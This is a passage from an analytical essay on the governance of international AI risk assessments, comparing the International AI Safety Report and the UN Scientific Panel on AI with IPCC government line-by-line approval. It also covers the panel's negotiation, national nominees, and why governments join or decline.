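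Pouget and Dennis (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argued for giving the report a permanent host that includes more countries. They considered the network of institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, and saw weaknesses in all three. China has taken part in the report so far, but it was not a founding member of the network and does not belong to the OECD, so it might stop taking part if the report moved to either. The International Science Council does not have this problem, but governments are not members and might feel less bound to read what it publishes.

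A move to the OECD might also weaken the chair, who can overrule all the governments involved under the British arrangement, including, at least formally, Britain's. The OECD's member governments are used to having a say in what it publishes and might not accept a chair with that power.

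## How much say governments should have over the text

Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries of climate science line by line, and OECD governments could demand a similar say over the International AI Safety Report. Some people who want AI assessments to influence policy would like such an arrangement, while others think it would spoil the assessments.

The case for government approval has three steps:

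1. States act on scientific findings only if they have accepted them.
2. States accept findings more readily if they helped to word them.
3. So a scientific body that lets governments approve its text makes them more likely to act on it later.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) cautiously defend some political influence over a panel's work. They expect it to make the work more relevant to governments, and they expect governments' support to bring a report more publicity and a greater effect on policy. They do not claim that a government will follow a report it has approved.

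Their caution is justified, because "accept" has two senses in the argument. A delegation can accept a sentence as a fair account of the science without its government accepting the finding as a reason to act. The United States relied on this difference at Katowice, after it had allowed the IPCC's summary to be approved. Approval probably doesn't commit a state to act, but it makes it hard for the state to complain later that scientists inserted a sentence unnoticed, and it requires the state's officials to read the text closely.

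A government may also accept a text it helped to word only because its changes removed whatever made it uncomfortable, in which case its acceptance is worth little.

Opponents of approval argue that it dilutes findings, since a text that needs every government's consent can contain only what the least willing one will tolerate. They also think it makes a report less credible, because readers who know that delegates edited a summary can't tell whether a finding was left out because it was weak or because it was inconvenient. Finally, they think approval takes too long. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and that of IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, at three. He is a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for the developing countries.

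### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

Much of this dispute is about which quality of an assessment matters most. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, studied why some scientific advice on the environment influences decisions and some does not. They argued that it needs three qualities:

- Credibility: the evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate.
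- Legitimacy: the people concerned see the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of their differing values.
- Salience: the results are relevant to the decisions that its users have to make.

Cash and colleagues found that efforts to increase the relevance, credibility or legitimacy of scientific information often reduce one of the other two. For example, government approval can make a process look fairer to states while making the science look less independent. Similarly, the UN Panel can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, which makes its work more timely, but Oweke notes that these briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny.

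Governments made conflicting demands of the UN Panel when its co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Uruguay asked on behalf of the developing countries whether the coming report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China also hoped for practical recommendations. India aligned itself with Uruguay's statement but warned the panel against drifting into "policy prescription". Yoshua Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it. He gave up some salience to protect the panel's credibility, and probably disappointed several of the governments that most wanted the panel to exist.

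Credibility and legitimacy don't always conflict. A report that prints a serious dissent can look fairer to the dissenter and more honest to other scientists. Oweke writes that governments widely agreed that the UN Panel needed protection from large technology companies. Such protection would help with both credibility and legitimacy.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC has used government approval for decades, so it offers the best test of these arguments. A summary for policymakers goes through roughly these steps:

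1. Member governments agree on the outline of the full report and nominate authors. A bureau of elected scientists selects the authors.
2. The authors draft the report and a short summary of it. Outside experts comment first, and then experts and governments comment on a second draft.
3. Governments send written comments on the final draft of the summary, and the authors revise it again.
4. Delegates and lead authors meet, usually for about a week. The chair of the session puts one sentence at a time on a screen. Delegates propose changes, and the authors advise whether the underlying chapters support them.
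5. If delegates get stuck, a smaller "contact group" looks for wording that everyone can live with.
6. When nobody objects any longer, the chair declares the sentence approved and moves on. If no wording works, the passage usually comes out.
7. The delegates accept the full report as a whole, without going through its sentences. The authors correct any inconsistencies between the chapters and the approved summary.

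When authors and government delegates meet to discuss the text, the authors can resist a sentence that the evidence doesn't support, which makes it hard for a government to insert a falsehood. They have much less power to keep a true sentence that a government wants removed.

*A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts and found that summaries usually grow during government review and approval, by 17 to 53% in recent assessments. In the one summary tracked through every stage, most of the changes came before the final session, when the drafters were responding to written comments. Changes at the session tended to add examples, policy relevance and nuance. Several of the researchers had helped to run an IPCC working group, so they were not neutral about the process, but anyone with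 the drafts can check the word counts. A longer summary may still be weaker if the added words are qualifications.

Mach and colleagues also found exceptions where the text got shorter, typically because the subject was politically sensitive and delegates couldn't agree. The best-known case is the 2014 summary on mitigation (ways to reduce emissions), which delegates approved in Berlin. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that a contact group deleted almost 75% of that chapter's section of the summary in about two hours, including nearly 80% of the explanations and examples under the main headings. One or two countries were sometimes enough to remove a sentence. Delegates also removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income group.

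Stavins was complaining about cuts to his own team's text, and his percentages cover one section of one summary. But that section dealt with how states cooperate on climate change, and the figures showed how much different groups of countries emitted. Both bore directly on the negotiations that produced the Paris Agreement the following year. The 2018 summary on 1.5°C went through the same procedure and kept its finding on how fast emissions must fall. That finding was alarming, but it did not specify which countries should make the cuts. Judging from these two cases, findings that single out particular states seem most at risk during approval.

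An AI assessment would contain many such findings. In its July report, for example, the UN Panel estimated the American and Chinese shares of leading AI computing power. Under the IPCC's procedure, either country could have blocked that estimate until the others changed or dropped it.

Delegates in Berlin could not change the substance of the full chapter, and Stavins recommended that people read it instead of the summary. That limits the damage more for specialists than for ministers, who are unlikely to read beyond the summary.

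The approval session takes up only a small part of the IPCC's six- or seven-year cycle, which is long mostly because its authors assess an enormous literature and respond to several rounds of comments. An annual AI report could probably accommodate a week-long approval session, but it would be harder to fit in the months in which nearly 200 governments read a draft and settle their positions. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report was already dated after eight weeks. Approval may also take more than a week, since Oweke observes that it has become harder at the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised.

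### The negotiation over the UN Panel

Governments faced this choice in 2025, when they negotiated the terms of the UN Panel. The main advocates of a role for governments were the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries. In February the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a model "akin to the IPCC", in which government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau, and independent experts would staff the working groups. In March it called for "a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility", which it thought required separate roles for states and scientists.

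Costa Rica and Spain led the talks and tried several compromises. Their opening draft paired 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General with a 40-member advisory committee elected by the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*, civil society groups objected to the draft's "government-centric approach" and asked for safeguards against both corporate capture and domination by states.

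The May draft moved closer to what the developing countries wanted. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a new "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly would meet twice a year to discuss the experts' work and give them input. It would also elect half of a 20-member committee that would choose the experts. The June draft, less than three weeks later, dropped both bodies. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it left the Secretary-General to recommend 40 experts to the General Assembly and added independence to the panel's principles.

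Delegates kept bargaining over smaller points. Under the June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General was to give "due consideration" to states' nominees. That phrase was missing from the July revision, which had the same title (United Nations, 2025), but returned in the resolution adopted in August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The June draft also only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the July draft and the final resolution required them to do so.

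Oweke, who was a party to the dispute, recalls that the developing countries argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative guidance, and for more involvement in nominations. He writes that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. A plenary of governments on the IPCC's model would have been more than a tenuous link, so he may be describing the position the developing countries retreated to after June.

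Statements on the day of adoption suggest that neither side was entirely happy. The European Union's representative stressed that it had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Group of 77 joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its priorities. It still wanted the new bodies to continue "under a strong intergovernmental framework".

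Interests as well as principles may explain the division. Many developing countries have few researchers at the frontier of AI, so a plenary with a seat for every state would have given them influence they lack in the field. Richer countries could expect an open search for outstanding experts to find many of their own nationals.

Governments did keep some powers. The General Assembly appoints the members, no more than two of whom may share a nationality, and it can "hear views" in a meeting with the co-chairs up to twice a year. It also decides whether the panel continues, and the resolution allows it to consider this during a wider review of digital cooperation at its session beginning in September 2027, a few months after the panel is due to present its first comprehensive report. Several governments are among the donors who make voluntary contributions. No state can strike out a sentence,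 but the experts will presumably write knowing that states together could close the panel down.

### The rules the UN Panel made for itself

The resolution gives the panel no procedure for settling disagreements or approving a report, and does not specify who should write these rules. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of member states decides such rules, and a bureau administers them. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have had to do both, without guidance from governments.

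The panel does not appear to have published a rulebook. Its co-chairs gave the fullest public account of its methods to the General Assembly in June 2026. Bengio said the 40 members had divided themselves among seven working groups by expertise. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the content. Members could attend other groups' meetings and read their drafts. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions, and all 40 members met weekly.

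At a retreat in Madrid in April, the members discussed what to do if one of them disagreed strongly enough with a conclusion to hold up the whole report. They agreed that everyone would read the full text at the end and decide whether to sign off on it. A member who refused could not veto the majority's view, but could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had used this option.

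The procedure resembles the 2024 rules of the International AI Safety Report, which also let people dissent but not block. On the UN Panel, however, the dissenters would be its own authors, and governments have no nominees who comment on drafts. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

Excluding governments did not remove the pressure towards cautious wording. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told the Assembly that "consensus has a cost" because when 40 scientists from different backgrounds must agree, they "build toward the center". She asked delegates to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Any group that wants nearly everyone's agreement will dilute its findings to some degree. Critics of the IPCC blame governments for this dilution, and governments do make it worse when they have something to lose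 from a particular finding.

### The dispute over the UN Panel's independence

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, published a week after the panel's *Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the panel had not shown itself to be independent. They said readers had no way to check its independence, but did not allege that any company or government had captured it.

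They also wrote that forty experts from many disciplines and regions will disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it makes their disagreement visible. Instead they found "a smoothed broad consensus" and a remark that no member endorsed every point. They asked the panel to publish meeting summaries and explain how it weighs evidence, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views. They wanted the wording to indicate how confident the experts are in each finding.

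The other main part concerned conflicts of interest. The report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes individual declarations in a searchable database. They asked for similar declarations, a standing committee that could exclude members from discussions where they had a conflict, and pooled funding that no donor could tie to a particular output. They also noted that the panel warns about AI developers' safety assessments but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about capabilities.

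Neither co-chair seems to have replied to the article. Their June briefing came before it but answers some of these points. The dissent procedure gave every member a chance to put an objection in print, so the members had at least planned for disagreement. But it only covers members who object strongly enough to use it, and readers can't tell from it which findings were narrowly agreed and which were obvious to everyone. Bengio also said that the members had sometimes settled for what "a sufficient majority" supported, but he didn't give a number. That is very close to the threshold Tucker and colleagues asked about.

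Ressa told the Assembly that members continually disclose their interests, that the panel strictly limits access to its meetings and documents, and that members raise concerns about undue influence openly with one another. The resolution requires the disclosures but not their publication, so the public has to trust that the panel handles them well. That is a lot to ask when, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. Ukraine also raised a possible conflict of interest when the Assembly appointed the members, involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

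The demand for published declarations seems well founded, since they would take little effort and other scientific bodies already use them. Whether to publish records of deliberations is harder to decide, because the panel includes nationals of China, Iran and Russia, and some members might speak less freely if officials at home could read what they said. Secrecy makes the panel harder to check, but it may protect members from the state influence that Tucker and colleagues worry about.

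They also asked for a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, a request that finds unlikely support among member states. Oweke reports that member states were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The UN says that office and its head now coordinate the secretariat, with members from two other agencies.

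Tucker and colleagues also questioned why the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, noting that both match the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. In June, Ressa listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the subjects the panel had discussed for its briefs, but the first brief, in September, was about loss of control. The Hugging Face breach that summer gave the panel a good reason to take up that subject, but without a published method for choosing topics, outsiders can't tell how much the breach influenced the choice.

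One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article disclosed. In 2025 the critics' laboratory had proposed its own design, in which a scientific advisory board would provide oversight and peer review (AI Policy Lab, 2025). Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) was much more favourable to the same text, praising its "unity and cohesion" and treating the experts' agreement within a few months as its real value.

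### Two proposals

In April 2025, while the negotiation was still open, Morse and colleagues proposed a design that would have given governments a say over the text without giving each of them a veto. The General Assembly would elect 40 states to an advisory council for three-year terms, with seats for each region and an expectation that the leading AI countries would belong. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none with direct ties to industry or government, would write the annual report, and the council would then review it.

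The experts' wording would stand by default. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 votes. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus, and failing that, by the same majority. Morse and colleagues point out that the General Assembly also needs two-thirds for its most important decisions. They recognise that allowing a majority vote departs from the IPCC's consensus rule, and justify it by the need to publish every year.

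The proposal changes what a single unhappy government can do:

| Body | Who settles the wording | What one objecting government can do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (summaries) | Delegates, by consensus | Hold up a sentence until the others change or drop it |
| Council proposed by Morse and colleagues | Experts, unless 27 of 40 states vote for a change | Add a footnote |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Have its nominee's objection printed, under the 2024 rules |
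| UN Panel | Its 40 members | Give its views at the General Assembly |

Under this design, one or two countries could not have deleted text as they did in Berlin, but a large bloc still could. The Group of 77 and China has 134 of the UN's 193 members, so if the council mirrored the whole membership, the bloc would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than it needed to rewrite the report. The bloc's members disagree on many issues and would rarely all vote together, but the possibility would still worry any rich country that wanted to keep governments away from the text. Any 14 states could also withhold approval, and the proposal does not explain what would then happen to the report.

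The design would have made political edits easier to spot, because the working groups would publish their own reports in preliminary form as soon as they had approved them. If the council later removed a finding from the annual report, anyone could look up what the experts had written.

In their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Pouget and Dennis had suggested dividing the work between two bodies instead. The UN would run a broad process that covered many issues and involved member states, while independent scientists would produce an annual report on the risks of advanced AI. The UN process would have more legitimacy, and the scientists' report would be more credible and quicker to produce, so neither would have to meet every demand.

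The present arrangement superficially resembles the one Pouget and Dennis proposed, with the UN Panel as the broad body and the International AI Safety Report as the narrow one. But they wanted the UN process to engage member states, and the 2025 negotiation removed most of the mechanisms for that. Governments now have less say over the UN's text than over the report that Britain hosts, where the participating governments' nominees read the drafts. The two bodies also cover some of the same topics, and in June Britain asked the UN Panel how it would avoid duplicating the other report.

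Morse and colleagues suggested bringing the two efforts closer together by making the UK AI Security Institute vice-chair of the UN working group on capabilities and risks, which would make it easier to combine the reports later. If the reports stay separate and governments ever gain more control over the UN's text, readers could compare it with a report that governments had not edited. But a government could also cite whichever report was milder.

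## How governments decide, and why most take part

Most governments leave these reports to the ministry that deals with industry, science or digital technology. Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, announced his country's signature in *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*. Judith Collins, New Zealand's minister for science, innovation and technology, did the same for her country a year later in *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. The US nominee for the Expert Advisory Panel came from the Department of Commerce.

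Governments vote and make statements on the UN Panel in the General Assembly through their permanent missions in New York, which answer to foreign ministries. A government's industry ministry can therefore be reading drafts of Bengio's report while its foreign ministry votes on the UN Panel, and the two ministries may have different views of either one.

China divides the work among even more bodies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the foreign ministry, the state planning commission and the ministries of industry, education and science as joint organisers of the July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai. The cyberspace and data regulators planned their own events that month. Chinese officials do not seem to have said which of these bodies chose the country's nominee for the Expert Advisory Panel.

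### The nominees

The UK government's list of July 2025 gives a job title for each member of the panel. At that point 28 of the 30 countries had someone in place. Sorted by employer, they fall into four groups:

| Nominee's position | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Official in a ministry or state agency | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
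| Academic or head of a research institute | 7 | Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain |
| Company executive | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
| Member of a body between government and research | 4 | Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |

The EU, the OECD and the UN also sent officials. South Korea's entry in the list needs correcting, because it gives the nominee exactly the same title as Nigeria's. The January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, places him at Seoul National University. Whether the four nominees in the last group count as officials is a matter of judgement. They include a fellow of the Dutch council that advises the government on policy and the chair of an expert committee on AI in Ukraine. Counting all four as officials brings the total to 19 out of 28.

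None of the 15 officials worked for a foreign or defence ministry. Türkiye's nominee came closest, as head of foreign relations at the industry ministry.

A government that sends an official can say that its own view reached the writers, and it gains someone inside the administration who knows the text. But it also has to answer for what that person says. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom chose chief science advisers, who can comment on a draft as scientists and report back as officials. This is probably the best choice for a government that wants influence without too much responsibility for each remark.

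A government can disown an academic nominee more easily, though not always completely. China's nominee, Yi Zeng, works for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, so foreign readers may think he speaks for his government. Governments also blur the line between nominee and representative. The Australian government describes its nominee to the 2026 edition, a research director at the national science agency, as "Australia's representative".

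Academics also have a weaker channel into government. Spain nominated Nuria Oliver, who directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante. In its announcement, *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the institute says members should promote the findings at home to guide policymakers and technologists. An institute can hold talks and brief journalists, but it can't submit a paper to the cabinet.

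Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, who knows the industry and whose comments no Japanese ministry has to defend. But his job creates a possible conflict of interest. Bengio kept companies from reviewing the interim report to avoid such conflicts, yet The Independent listed Kitano among the panel's members when Britain announced them in February 2024. Sony is not a leading developer of frontier AI, so the conflict is smaller than it would be for someone from Google or OpenAI.

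### How officials clear a text

Two official documents show how a government gets from a draft to an endorsement. Both concern political statements on AI. Such statements commit a government to slightly more than a scientific report does, so the approval process for a report is unlikely to be stricter.

In May 2024 the EU had to decide whether to sign three texts at the Seoul summit: a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement and a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. On 8 May the European Commission asked the Council, where the member states' governments sit, for permission to sign on the EU's behalf. Five days later the Council's secretariat forwarded the request to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. The covering note, the Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024), is headed "Approval of a non-binding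 instrument" and marked as an "I/A" item, the label for business that ambassadors and ministers normally approve without debate. The summit opened on 21 May, so the 27 governments had less than two weeks to object.

New Zealand's foreign and science ministers had about a day to decide whether the country should endorse a joint statement on AI at the Pax Silica summit in Washington. Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. On 23 June 2026, officials sent the ministers the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's submission, *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026), and asked them to approve attendance and endorsement by 24 June. The officials proposed to inform the Prime Minister by the same deadline. The summit began on 25 June.

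Lawyers mainly need to establish whether a text binds the state, and the heading on the EU's note makes that clear. Governments seldom publish their legal advice, so anything more about the lawyers' role is inference. Two governments had a legal specialist on the Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025. The American nominee was a deputy general counsel, and Italy's was a legal expert working for the undersecretary for digital transformation.

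Instructions to delegates are easiest to trace at the UN, where most states let a group speak for them. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel in February 2026, Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, and Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. A government can also give its delegates separate instructions. Ukraine joined the statement in which Cyprus welcomed the panel, but abstained on the appointments because of the expert Russia had nominated.

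Governments' decisions are least documented for the International AI Safety Report. No government seems to have published the instructions it gave its nominee, if it gave any, or explained why it picked that person. It is also unclear who in each government agreed to the country's listing in 2026. A deputy general counsel presumably clears her comments with someone before sending them, but a professor in São Paulo may not.

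### What a change of government does

Countries often change their nominee when the government, or even just the minister, changes. Five of the 30 countries replaced or lost theirs between January and July 2025. The American change came after a new president took office. Australia's seat was vacant within two months of Husic leaving the industry ministry, although his party had just won an election. Australia had a nominee again by February 2026, so the vacancy looks more like an administrative delay than a change of policy. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 list still includes France and Ireland but no longer names their July 2025 nominees.

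British support for the report survived a change of governing party. Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary, called it "one part of the enduring legacy" of the Bletchley summit, and Labour ministers have since signed the forewords to both full editions. But the emphasis has changed. In the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, presented the assessment of risk largely as a way of getting people to use AI. He wrote that a shared understanding of AI will "build trust, enable adoption" and help the technology to deliver prosperity.

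New Zealand's position also shifted around an election. It did not sign the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, as ITP's *Responsible AI toolkits launched as nations release the Bletchley Declaration on AI* noted at the time. This may be because a caretaker government was in office after the October election, and such governments usually avoid new commitments. The next government signed a text from the Seoul summit in May 2024 and joined the declaration in October 2024.

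American policy has changed most, and party does not fully explain it. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's principles on AI in 2019 and helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, in 2020. The Biden administration added the Bletchley Declaration, a UN resolution and a Council of Europe treaty. The second Trump administration then broke with the approach of both Biden's administration and Trump's first.

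### Reasons for taking part

A joint report can give small states expertise that they could not assemble themselves. Iran's representative made a similar point about developing countries generally when the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel, saying that they must be able to benefit from impartial scientific guidance. But anyone can download the finished report for free, including governments that took no part in it, so the need for expertise better explains why a state like Rwanda would want the report to exist than why it would join. By joining, Rwanda also gets a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, the head of a technology policy centre, who sees a full draft before publication and can explain the report to ministers at home.

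A state can get a say in the agenda only by taking part. The Group of 77 has repeatedly asked for such a say. In August 2025 Iraq, speaking for the group, said the "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance was key, according to the United Nations. Six months later, Uruguay called for the "fair inclusion" of the same countries.

Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, has done well by this standard. One of its nationals is among the 40 members of the UN Panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Its ambassador appears beside South Korea's on the UN's page for the Global Dialogue, apparently as co-chair of the next session. The co-chairs of the first session drafted the note on its themes and summarized what governments had said, so the position carries some influence over what the meeting discusses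 and what people remember of it.

China also wants to shape the agenda, and its statements resemble those of the Group of 77. In February 2026 its representative urged the UN Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. CSIS quotes an earlier Chinese warning that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, treats the UN as the main forum for governing AI.

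CSIS interprets all this as strategy. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees governance through the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain soft power, especially while the United States withdraws, and that international norms agreed by consensus would dilute American influence. CSIS cites Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu's speech to the Security Council condemning "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls.

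That account plausibly explains China's enthusiasm for the UN, but it fits the International AI Safety Report less well. The report's secretariat comes from a British and a Canadian institute, and China has one adviser among about thirty. China also joined the effort at Bletchley, when the United States was still a full participant and China had no absence to fill. CSIS itself notes that China's position has hardly changed since then. China may take part simply because doing so keeps it informed about what Western experts think and requires only one professor's time. State media have been friendly to the report. China Daily quoted Bengio's remark that working with the experts had left him hopeful, but the article appeared in the paper's global edition, so it is poor evidence of what Beijing tells its own public.

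The EU has a domestic reason to take part, because it already has a binding AI law. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, its representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible, independent baseline of scientific evidence and cautioned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. Companies under strict rules tend to complain that competitors elsewhere don't face the same rules. If other governments accept the same account of the risks, the EU can more easily defend its law as a response to evidence, and those governments have more reason to adopt similar rules. The argument works only if nobody can dismiss the account as European, which fits the EU's insistence on independence. In February, Cyprus called the panel's excellence and independence "essential to its legitimacy".

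Viola did not say that the EU takes part to protect its law, and the EU has other motives. Denmark, speaking for the bloc in 2025, was pleased that the consensus on the UN Panel showed the UN was still relevant. A shared account of the risks has also not settled the argument inside Europe. The summer of Viola's speech, the EU postponed the law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

Hosts also gain prestige. Narayan's foreword refers to the "landmark Summits" since Bletchley and mentions Britain's AI Security Institute. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his own foreword that India, as host of the 2026 summit, "has a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts". He tied safety to inclusion and to the readiness of institutions in the Global South. To some extent he described the report India would have liked, since he credited the 2026 edition with reviewing the concentration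 of power although it had dropped its section on market concentration.

Smaller countries have sought the same standing at the UN. Spain offered to hold the UN Panel's first meeting in person. At the opening in Geneva, El Salvador's ambassador called it "an absolute honor" to have guided the Dialogue alongside Estonia, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

Britain gains prestige from hosting one report, but it also supports the other. Its representative told the General Assembly that trust in the UN Panel's independence and rigour would decide how widely governments used its reports. He urged the Panel's members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. This was good advice, and it would also be useful for the report Britain hosts, because the only published rules for that report covered its first edition.

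Finally, taking part requires little of a government, and this probably matters in nearly every case. When Collins announced that New Zealand was joining the Bletchley Declaration, she began with what AI could do for productivity, innovation and economic development, and added that people must develop and use it safely. Her government could hold both views without changing any laws.

Because the texts contain no duties, a state can also endorse several with different aims. The United States leads Pax Silica but rejects the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the Panel with Spain, and El Salvador was about to co-chair the Dialogue, yet Tanner and colleagues list both among the ten new partners that joined Pax Silica around its June summit, less than two weeks before the Dialogue opened. The EU and Germany joined too. These states' choices were compatible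 because supply chains and scientific assessment are different subjects. The states were keeping on good terms with everyone, which is easy when texts are non-binding. For the same reason, a signature reveals little about what a state would give up to reduce the risks.

### What governments wanted from the Global Dialogue

Before the Global Dialogue, its organisers spent six months asking governments, companies, researchers and civil society what they wanted from it. They received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

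The ranking is only a rough measure of governments' priorities. Respondents could select up to four of seven themes from the General Assembly's resolution and were not asked to order them, according to the question reproduced in the OECD's submission (2026). The ranking therefore presumably reflects how often each group selected a theme, and a government that selected both safety and capacity-building would have counted equally for each. The question was also about priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", which mixes what a respondent finds important with what it plans to work on. ITU's announcement does not give the number of governments that replied or the size of capacity-building's lead.

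The result may also depend on which governments replied. The Group of 77 and China make up about 70% of the UN's members, so if the governments that replied were even roughly representative, developing countries could have put capacity-building first whatever Canada or Japan answered. The result is therefore weak evidence that governments in general care less about safety than companies or researchers do.

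Developing countries such as Iraq and Uruguay explained their support for the UN Panel mainly in terms of access, inclusion and development, and hardly mentioned the dangers of frontier AI. The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in a single resolution, so a government that mostly wanted computing power and training had to accept the panel to get the forum where it could ask for them. Many governments probably accepted the panel for that reason. Their support may then depend on getting some of that help, and could fade if the UN produces little besides reports.

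A government can want capacity and still care about risk. If it has nobody who can test a model, it can do little with a warning about one. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN Panel's report attributes the AI divide partly to weak governance and public services, as well as to a lack of infrastructure and talent. Some of the governments that ticked capacity-building may have wanted people who can test models, but the questionnaire does not distinguish them from those that wanted data centres.

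The meeting followed the governments' order of priorities. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw emerging agreement: the promise and wider effects of AI, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The first two include capacity. Safety had its own thematic session in Geneva but is not one of the four areas, although the co-chairs mention risks and harms under other headings.

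The scientists may still have widened the discussion. At a meeting of policy specialists later that month, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several participants said that the UN Panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the talks in Geneva abstract. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue after July, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session.

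## Why governments decline

Taking part requires so little of a government that the few refusals stand out, and reporters and other delegations want to know the reason. Some governments explain themselves at length, while others, such as Paraguay when it voted against the UN Panel's members in February 2026, leave no explanation on the record. Governments have given, or their conduct suggests, about seven reasons, which differ in what it would take to bring the objector back.

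### The reasons

A government that appeals to sovereignty claims the right to decide about AI on its own territory, whatever an outside body concludes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that a flourishing future with AI depends on "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Governments that appeal to sovereignty do not always decline. CSIS observed that many other governments also stressed sovereignty when they discussed the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. Those governments concluded that states should have more say over the panel, and joined.

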